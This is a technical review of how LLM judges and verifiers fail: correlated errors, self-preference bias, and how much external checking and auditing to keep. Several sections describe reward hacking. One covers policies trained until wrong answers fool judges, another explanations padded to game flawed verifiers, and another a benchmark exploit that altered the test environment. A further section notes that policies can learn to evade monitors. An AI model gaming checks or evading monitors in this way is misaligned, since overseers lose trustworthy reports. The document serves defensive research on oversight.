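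Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both have accepted a false claim. For typical pairs of models on three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both accepted in their text verdicts were false, but this test could prove only 2% to 11% false. It misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

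Better models' mistakes aren't necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. This overstates how much the models share flaws in reasoning, because forecasters who all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors without any of them reasoning badly. But the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so chance events probably don't explain all of the correlation between the models.

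### How much a panel adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes k judges are worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1) · average correlation)

Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such judges would never raise that number above about 2.6.

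The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, it was 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than the best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through correlation. "Right" meant agreeing with most of 100 human annotators, often on ambiguous sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But in a test with pairs of chatbot responses, the judges' combined votes were also worth about two independent votes.

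A majority can also outvote the one judge that is right. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5% of the time and the majority vote 84.3%.

Requiring every judge to accept an answer reduces false positives further, but it also rejects more right answers. If three independent judges each accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the unanimous panel accepts 73% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones. Correlation between the judges' errors raises both figures.

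### Judges and their own model's answers

A judge from the policy's own family may be especially likely to accept its errors. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from physicians, then each ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

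Showing the models' names reduced this preference by only 0.09 places, so hiding names offers little protection against it. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by 1.27 places, though this figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers. The judges' disagreements were self-serving, but the study doesn't show which judges were right because the physicians' review was incomplete.

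*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided that problem by using criteria that a program can check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed software test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so this is a large multiple of a small error rate. Most other judges had much smaller ratios, and some showed no self-preference. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias on an instruction-following test but didn't remove it.

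GPT-5's result could arise without favouritism, because a model's failed programs contain bugs it missed while writing them and may well miss again when judging. Either cause has the same effect on someone relying on the verdict.

Judges may also favor text because it is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models, with no model judging its own responses. Each family's judge gave that family's responses 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. The judges also assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this difference in predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that predictability caused the effect.

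Other researchers doubt that judges really prefer their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then judge one another's choices. With no writing style to recognize, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. But labelling a selection as the judge's own, rather than another model's, raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

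Chae and colleagues report that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality. A test in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference for any of three families. The size of the bias evidently depends on the task and on how researchers measure it.

Using a judge from another model family still has a practical benefit. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that such judges often improved answers more than self-verification did. Stronger models were less effective at checking their own solutions and more effective at checking those from other families. This is compatible with stronger models having more correlated errors, because a judge that makes fewer errors can still catch more mistakes.

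### Errors that fool other models

Most of these measurements used answers that nobody had optimized to pass a judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests what happens after such optimization. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers, and was then trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. Neither the policy nor the judge saw the answer key, which Zhou used only to measure their accuracy.

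Zhou also turned off the model's reasoning mode, which limited its accuracy to about 21% and left many errors for training to work on. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. On a 128-problem subset, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. When training rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's scores did not inflate.

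Zhou then gave the policy's answers to judges that had taken no part in the training. These are their false-positive rates:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The table shows the most favourable of three runs, and the panel's average after training was 65%. In the run shown, the panel accepted 64% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so its approval raised the chance that an answer was correct from 20% to only about 23%.

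Correlation between the judges explains little of this failure. Independent judges with the same three false-positive rates would still have jointly accepted 47% of wrong answers. The larger problem is that the judges were poor to begin with, and training against one of them made all three worse, including the Llama and Gemma judges, which were not used in training.

Training against the panel itself was no better. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the false-positive rate of a held-out Qwen3-14B judge rose from 56% to 85%.

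Selection had a similar effect without any training. On coding problems, choosing the program the judge rated highest out of 16 widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points. The chosen programs passed the real tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single sampled program.

### Making the judge answer first

Changing how the judge reached its verdict helped much more than adding judges. When the judge was told to solve each problem itself and reject when unsure, its false-positive rate was still 71.9% on the 128-problem subset. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only an exact match. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but its rate fell to 1.2%. The same rule reduced a Llama judge's rate to 3.5%.

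Zhou attributes the improvement to removing the influence of the answer the judge has been shown. But the rule also makes the judge do more computation. The policy solved about 20% of the problems without reasoning, while the same model solved 93% when it had to answer as a judge. Some of the judge's advantage therefore probably came from the extra computation, and the policy might have avoided many of the errors if it had been allowed to do the same.

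A version of the judge that never saw the policy's answer also worked as a training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

How far a judge's pass rate can exceed the policy's accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) · false-positive rate − accuracy · share of right answers rejected

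Only wrong answers can add to the gap, so it can never exceed 1 − accuracy. That limit is 80 percentage points at 20% accuracy and 10 at 90%.

When the judge answers first, its own ability limits how often it accepts wrong answers. If its answer is independent of the policy's, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on the problems the policy got wrong, which was about 7% here. The measured rate was lower, at 1.2%, because two wrong numbers rarely match. On true-or-false questions, two wrong answers always match, so the rate would reach the limit. The 71.9% rate for Zhou's judge is about ten times the limit, which suggests that the judge either didn't solve the problem as instructed or let the policy's answer influence its own.

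This kind of independence doesn't help when the judge and the policy share a false belief, because the judge will write down the same wrong answer and accept the policy's. The judge also has to be able to solve the problem. On the coding task, answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64. The rule also requires answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't extend easily to essays or advice.

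Inflation was smaller or absent in several settings. When the policy could reason before answering, it was right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the judge's pass rate stayed slightly below the policy's accuracy. The effect was weaker for a Llama policy with a strict judge, and two of five runs with a Gemma policy showed no inflation.

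However, the gap can be small even when the judge misses many errors. In one of the runs with reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers, but the gap was only 9 points because the policy gave few wrong answers.

Different weights are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful check. After the policy was trained, Gemma accepted 92% of its wrong answers when it judged them by reading. Qwen3-4B, the model the policy was trained from, accepted about 1% when it had to answer the question itself before judging.

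### Errors that training can exploit

A judge's error rate alone doesn't show how much harm it will do when used as a reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features determined each decision. An exact verifier rewarded explanations that cited those features and no others.

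The researchers also trained the model against deliberately flawed verifiers while the exact one scored every response. The true score started at 0.73:

| What the training verifier checked | Its own final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right features (average of two runs) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| The cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| The cited features included the important ones | 0.97 | 0.69 |
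| The decision was correct, whatever the reasons | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Two of the flawed verifiers did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite them. In one explanation, it cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. The verifier that checked only the decision gave almost every response full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

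Random mistakes weakened learning but didn't lead to this kind of exploitation. Before training, the verifier that checked whether the features were enough preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time, and one that misread 30% of citations at random did so 31% of the time. A policy can learn to pad its explanations, but it can't learn to cause a random misreading. A second judge is therefore most useful if it penalizes the tricks that the first one misses.

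Using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm in this task. The damage from ignoring padding appeared in all ten replication runs, though its size varied.

### New labels need new evidence

A judge that keeps training needs labels from another source, but labels from another model may only repeat mistakes that the models share. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, compared sources of labels in a reinforcement learning experiment where they could measure true reward by executing the policy's outputs. With a frozen reward model, the reward model's score rose while the true reward fell by 90%. When they refitted the same reward model on the results of executing 10% of the outputs, the policy ended with six times as much true reward as it did with the frozen model.

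It also did better than refitting on the same number of labels from a language-model judge. Both updates kept the reward model current, so the advantage came from the content of the labels. However, six times a greatly reduced reward may still be a decline, and the planned alarm for detecting drift failed its first test.

### A judge that stayed calibrated

A learned judge doesn't always fail when a policy is trained against it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 26-billion-parameter judge to estimate the probability that a mathematics answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it scored 0.8 would be correct. They then froze the judge and used its probabilities to train Qwen3-1.7B.

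Over 100 steps, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% it reached when trained on the answer key. With random rewards, it reached 72.8%. Over 25,600 responses from the changing policy, the judge's average calibration error was 0.074. Its average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, and there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge.

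This is good evidence that an external judge can stay reliable through a short training run, but weaker evidence that calibration was the reason. Another judge built on the same base model had nearly twice the calibration error, yet it also showed no growing inflation and raised accuracy to 75.5%. The difference from 76.8% could be noise. Both judges were about 15 times the size of the policy, which could reason before answering and was right most of the time. Zhou's policy was right only a fifth of the time and had a judge its own size.

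Calibration can also fail when the policy moves to harder problems, because a favourable verdict is less likely to be right when fewer answers are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw this when they trained the policy only on problems it usually failed. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Accuracy on MATH500 then rose to only 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the policy was trained on the answer key.

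The judge was also overconfident about code, which it could read but not run. Before calibration, only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 were correct. Recalibrating it with 100 labelled programs reduced its calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. Recalibration can make its confidence more realistic on average, but finding out whether a particular program fails a hidden test still requires running it.

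## How much external checking to keep after internalization

Running a program to check it costs more than having the policy read it, and asking an expert usually costs more than either. So a developer who has trained a policy to score its own answers will want to keep as few outside checks as possible.

It isn't safe to drop external checks entirely, because the training record alone can't show whether the verifier is accepting wrong responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and may also accept some wrong ones. Suppose two versions of a training run differ only in that every accepted response is correct in one, while some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the samples, rewards, gradients and weights follow the same distribution. An alarm that uses only a record of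 these must go off equally often in both runs, however complete the record is.

They also prove that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct responses, because the same record would fit a case in which the errors and the correct responses were swapped. A KL penalty has this limitation too. The proof only rules out guarantees. Someone who reads the responses may well spot a trick, but doing so takes knowledge of correctness from outside the record, which makes it a form of auditing.

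An early rise in correctness also doesn't guarantee that training will keep improving it. In one of their simulations, 30% of the responses that the verifier accepted at the start were wrong, and training first raised correctness and then lowered it. Correctness kept rising when 10% were wrong at the start, and fell from the beginning when 50% were.

A developer can keep outside checks in four places:

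| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verifier that selects or blocks responses in use | Individual bad responses, however rare | Errors that the verifier accepts | A check on every response, for as long as the service runs |
| Outside scores on a few training samples | Reward that rises without better responses | Errors that the outside scorer accepts, and problems that arise after training | Scores for a small share of samples |
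| A reward model refreshed on current responses | New kinds of response that the old reward model misjudges | Errors that appear between refreshes | New labels and another round of training |
| A held-out audit | The overall rate of remaining errors | Most rare errors | A few hundred trusted labels each time |

### Screening every response in use

A deployed verifier is the only one of the four that can stop a particular bad response from reaching a user. It plays much the same role as case-by-case refinement in semi-amortized inference. Suppose a policy gives a million answers, 2% of them wrong, and the verifier rejects 90% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. The verifier cuts the number of wrong answers that reach users from 20,000 to 2,000, but it also blocks 9,800 right answers. If the same verifier supplied the training reward, it will probably catch a smaller share of the wrong answers,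 because the policy has had a chance to learn which errors the verifier accepts.

Anthropic has run separate classifiers beside its most capable Claude models since 2025, mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons, although it also trains the models themselves to refuse such requests. In January 2026, the company's research page on next-generation constitutional classifiers described a design in which a small probe monitors the model's internal activations during every exchange and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and a fortyfold reduction in compute compared with its baseline classifier.

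The probe in that design is only partly external. Its weights are separate from the policy's, but its input comes from the policy's activations, so retraining the policy could make the probe less accurate. The stronger classifier doesn't have this weakness, but it checks only what the probe sends to it.

### Outside scores on a few training samples

Training with no outside scores usually goes badly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced true rewards with two that a model can compute itself. Rewarding the model's own certainty led to collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority of its answers helped only models already specialized in mathematics.

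A small number of true answers can help a lot, but it matters which ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using the majority answer as the label wherever they had no true one. These are the average accuracies on six benchmarks:

| Source of labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer for every problem | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
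| True answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True answers for a chosen 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Using a random fifth of the true answers gave almost no improvement. Using a chosen fifth gave the largest model 88% of the gain from using all of them instead of none, but gave the middle-sized model only 55%.

Wang and colleagues chose which problems to label by estimating how much the true answer would change the training signal. GRPO turns the rewards for a group of responses into a list of advantages, which determine how strongly to encourage or discourage each response. The value of a label is the distance between the lists that the true answer and the majority answer would produce. Nobody can compute this distance without the label, so small classifiers predict it from features such as response length and how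 far the answers agree. The method also discards unlabelled problems whose majority answer looks unreliable. Some of its advantage over random selection must come from discarding these problems, because random selection itself worked better when the researchers trained only on the labelled problems.

Random checks did much better in an experiment by Moya and colleagues. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After training without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted responses during training, 95.2% of test responses were correct. Auditing all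 of them raised this to 97.2%.

Their method first finds the update that would make the audited errors less likely. It then removes the part of that update that would change the overall acceptance rate. If g is the gradient of the verifier's reward and h is the gradient of the audited errors' probability, the correction is

−λ · (h − g · (g·h)/‖g‖²)

where λ sets its strength. As long as the verifier accepts every correct response and the acceptance rate is unaffected, any probability taken from accepted errors has to go to correct responses.

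The two experiments probably disagree because their errors were different. In the digit task, nearly all the accepted errors came from one trick, so discouraging it in the audited cases discouraged it in the others too. In mathematics, a true answer to one problem does little to correct a wrong majority answer to another, and the unchecked 80% of problems continued to supply wrong answers. A check is therefore most valuable when it also corrects many unchecked responses.

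This may also explain a result in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where a policy's reward came from an evaluator's answer to "Is the answer correct?" Showing the evaluator the true answer on as few as 1% of prompts substantially reduced reward hacking late in training. The paper attributes this to the few known answers anchoring the evaluator's notion of correctness, which would improve its verdicts on other prompts too.

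### A case where sparse checks beat full scoring

The strongest evidence for combining an internalized score with sparse outside checks comes from the second half of Chen and Pan's study of image generators. Their judge follows the policy's changing weights for the first 250 training steps, after which they freeze a copy and use it as the judge for the rest of training. The warm-up is meant to let the judge adjust to early changes in the images, but their comparison gives it little support, since outside scores fell almost as much with this copy as with the original weights.

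The current weights can still act as a judge, so the method measures drift by comparing their scores with those of a locked judge. For each of the 12 images the policy makes for a prompt, it subtracts the locked judge's score from the current judge's. It then averages the squared differences and smooths the result over time. When drift is high compared with the previous 200 steps, three outside preference models score the three images whose current scores most exceed the locked judge's. Covering 1/16 of all images this way requires outside scoring on a quarter of the steps (1/4 × 3/12 = 1/16).

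The outside scores replace the locked judge's scores for those three images. A line fitted to past checks estimates how much to correct the other nine scores, based on how far the current judge inflates each one. The locked judge also scores every image at four levels of added noise, which gives more information than a single score for the finished image.

The table gives GenEval scores out of 100 for two generators, with the time per training step for the first.

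| Source of the reward | Images scored outside | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5 | 73.0 | – |
| Locked judge alone, finished image only | None | 44.9 | 69.4 | 2.51 |
| Three preference models | All | 51.5 | 74.3 | 7.43 |
| Separate 7-billion-parameter judge | All | 56.0 | 76.8 | 10.38 |
| Locked judge, finished image only, with checks | 1/16 | 54.4 | 75.5 | 2.64 |
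| Full method | 1/16 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 2.91 |
| Full method | 1/32 | 57.5 | 77.4 | 2.72 |

When outside models scored 1/16 of the images, the full method beat the separate judge, which scored every image, by 4.2 points on Scale-RAE (the 95% confidence interval starts at 2.2). It also won on Show-o2 and on a second benchmark. Human raters judged that its Scale-RAE images matched the prompt better in 61% of comparisons, excluding ties. At 1/32, it was still ahead on both generators, but by margins small enough to be noise. At 1/64, it fell 2.5 points behind on Scale-RAE. Training at 1/16 was about 3.6 times as fast as with the separate judge, rather than 16 times, because generating the images takes time no matter how few of them the outside models score.

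The better scores depended on judging images at several noise levels. The version that judged only finished images scored 1.6 points below the separate judge on Scale-RAE, so checking fewer images cannot by itself explain the improvement. Chen and Pan did not give the separate judge the extra signal from several noise levels. Their result shows that a good internal score with sparse checks can beat full external scoring alone, but not what full external scoring would add to the same internal score.

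More outside scoring could do harm. When the three preference models scored every image, their average score rose by 1.39, compared with 0.34 under the full method at a scoring rate of 1/16, but GenEval improved much less than it did under the full method. The policy was probably learning to raise the preference scores in ways that had little to do with following the prompt. Sparse scoring limits this kind of exploitation. An exact verifier shouldn't have this problem, and in the digit task more auditing did help.

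Where the checks were placed mattered most when there were few of them. The drift-based method beat a fixed schedule by 0.2 points at 1/4 coverage, 1.7 at 1/16 and 3.4 at 1/64. But because the drift measure compares two versions of the same judge, it misses any error that both versions share.

The evidence also comes from only two generators, of about 1.5 and 3.9 billion parameters, over 2,000 training steps. Adding several levels of noise works for continuous image representations. Chen and Pan suggest that a language model could score unfinished responses instead, but did not test this. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on text, checking a well-chosen fifth of the problems worked almost as well as checking all of them.

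### Refreshing the reward model

A developer who keeps a separate reward model has to stop it from becoming outdated, as the frozen image judge did. The direct way is to sample responses from the current policy, collect new preferences between them, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment.

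Overoptimization fell from round to round as the small reward model came to agree more closely with the large one. In the first round, the true score dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at that distance. The gains shrank after the third round, though, and a small amount of overoptimization remained whichever options the researchers chose.

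Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best, but that version also had four times as much data by the end, so its advantage doesn't show that old comparisons are especially useful. Using only the latest comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still clearly improved on the first round, which is better evidence that fresh labels help.

Results also depended on the starting policy, and restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to lost variety in the policy's responses, which leaves later training little to choose between. Starting each round from a blend of earlier weights produced steady improvement, but the worst runs did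 not recover. A better reward model may therefore fail to correct a policy that has already exploited the old one, so developers should keep earlier checkpoints.

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to refresh the reward model with the old ones. They give each labelled pair of responses, y₁ and y₂, the weight

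π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) / (π₀(y₁|x) · π₀(y₂|x))

where π₀ is the policy that wrote the pair and π is the current policy. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write count for more. With unlimited data, minimizing the weighted loss gives the best reward model in its family for the current policy's responses.

With limited data, reweighting can let a few pairs dominate. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight, and for a fixed set of models, the number of labels needed to keep that bound constant grows roughly with the square of that weight. Reweighting also can't show how to judge a trick that appears in none of the labelled pairs. And it requires the original policy's probability for every response, which a developer may not have for data from elsewhere.

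On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, was 73.6% after three stages of reweighted training, compared with 62.9% after ordinary training. Most of this gain may not have come from the weights. The researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying too much, so a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely would count only about 10% more. Their method also lets the KL penalty follow the policy from stage to stage. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting is sound in principle, but these experiments are only weak evidence that it can replace new labels.

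### How large an audit has to be

An audit estimates how many errors remain. Suppose an auditor draws n accepted responses at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate among accepted responses is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 3/n, or about 1% for 300 responses. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and five raise it to 3.5%.

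At a million accepted answers a day, an error rate of 1% means 10,000 wrong answers. Lowering the upper bound on the error rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audited responses with no errors. If the auditor misses a fifth of all errors, a clean sample of 300 only puts the upper bound at about 1.25%, instead of 1%.

The sample must also be random. Chen and Pan's method sends suspicious images for outside scoring, which is sensible for training but would exaggerate the error rate across typical images. A developer who wants to use such checks both to train the model and to estimate its error rate has to record each response's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, though drawing a separate random sample is simpler.

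An audit's result also applies only to the kinds of questions it sampled. If users start asking harder ones, a larger share of accepted answers will be wrong, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

### Why an audit wears out

If a policy fails 15 of 300 audit cases and its developer trains it on those 15, it may soon pass all 300, but its error rate on other cases could still be almost 5%. The audit cases can no longer measure that rate, because the developer has chosen the policy partly for its success on them.

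Selection has a similar effect even if no audit case enters training. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a policy, each with an error rate of 1%, and audits each on 300 fresh cases. Each version has about a 5% chance of showing no errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is about 63%. If the developer releases that version and quotes its clean audit, the 95% confidence no longer applies.

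Training a policy against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the policy may learn to avoid detection while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

The remedy is to audit with each set of cases for only one decision. A developer might draw 300 random cases from recent use, audit the current policy on them, and decide whether to release it. The developer can then add those cases to the training data or use them to refresh the reward model, but should draw new cases for the next audit. Anyone comparing several versions should choose between them on one set and measure the chosen version on another.

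Fresh cases shouldn't be near copies of training data. Before training, Chen and Pan started with about 117,600 image captions and removed 191 that closely resembled benchmark prompts. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) held cases back in a different setting, a system that writes verifiers automatically. They tried 32 rounds of edits to the system and kept only the four that improved its results on a validation set, leaving a third set of tasks untouched. They also evaluated the system on two benchmarks added only after they had settled its main features.

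### Choosing the coverage

Whether to check a response depends on what a missed error costs. Let e be the chance that the response is wrong, s the share of wrong responses that the check catches, L the loss from a missed error, and c the cost of checking, including any right responses that it blocks. Checking pays for itself when

e · s · L > c

Suppose a check costs 10 cents and catches 80% of errors. If a missed error costs $50, checking every response is worthwhile when more than 0.25% of them are wrong. If a missed error costs $1, the threshold is 12.5%. An audit that finds no errors in 300 responses puts an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. That would justify checking only a sample if a missed error costs $1, but at $50 the audit would need to find no errors in about 1,200 responses.

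The audit's upper limit for e is safer to use than the observed rate, but it holds only for the policy that the auditor tested. If the distribution of accepted responses has since moved by a KL divergence of d nats, the error rate can have risen by as much as √(d/2), so a divergence of only 0.02 nats could raise a 1% limit to 11%. The real increase will usually be much smaller, because this bound assumes that every new response is wrong. Still, a developer can't apply an old audit to a retrained policy just because the policy seems to have changed very little.

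How much external checking to keep also depends on whether an exact check exists. A check is exact only if it tests the whole requirement and runs where the policy cannot interfere with it, and test suites don't always meet both conditions. Zhang and colleagues recount the history of SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. Reviewers discarded 68.3% of 1,699 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified drew its 500 tasks from those that remained. Even in this filtered set, the tests for 26 tasks turned out a year later to let incorrect patches pass. One exploit scored 100% without solving anything, because the tests ran in an environment that the submitted code could alter.

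Automatically written checks help only partly. The verifiers that Zhang and colleagues' system wrote agreed fairly well with official verdicts on customer-service tasks, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.47 on computer-terminal tasks. The verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, which wastes good responses but is usually less dangerous than accepting bad ones.

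Together, these considerations suggest the following rule:

| | A reliable exact check exists | Only learned judges or people can check |
|---|---|---|
| A missed error costs much more than a check | Check every response before use | Screen every response with a separate verifier, send doubtful ones to people, and audit after every update |
| A missed error costs little | Check every training sample, but only a random sample in use | Score a small share of training samples, with more where drift is high, and audit at regular intervals |

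To account for drift, the developer should return to the higher level of checking after any change to the policy, the verifier or the kind of question users ask, and stay there until a new audit supports a lower one. For the bottom right cell, 1/16 is a reasonable first guess for an image generator like Chen and Pan's. For a language model, Wang and colleagues' results suggest starting at a fifth or more and choosing the cases carefully.

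No audit of practical size can justify removing the screen when a single error could be catastrophic. To show that such errors occur in fewer than one in a million accepted responses, auditors would have to read about three million accepted responses without finding such an error, and the policy might well change before they finished.
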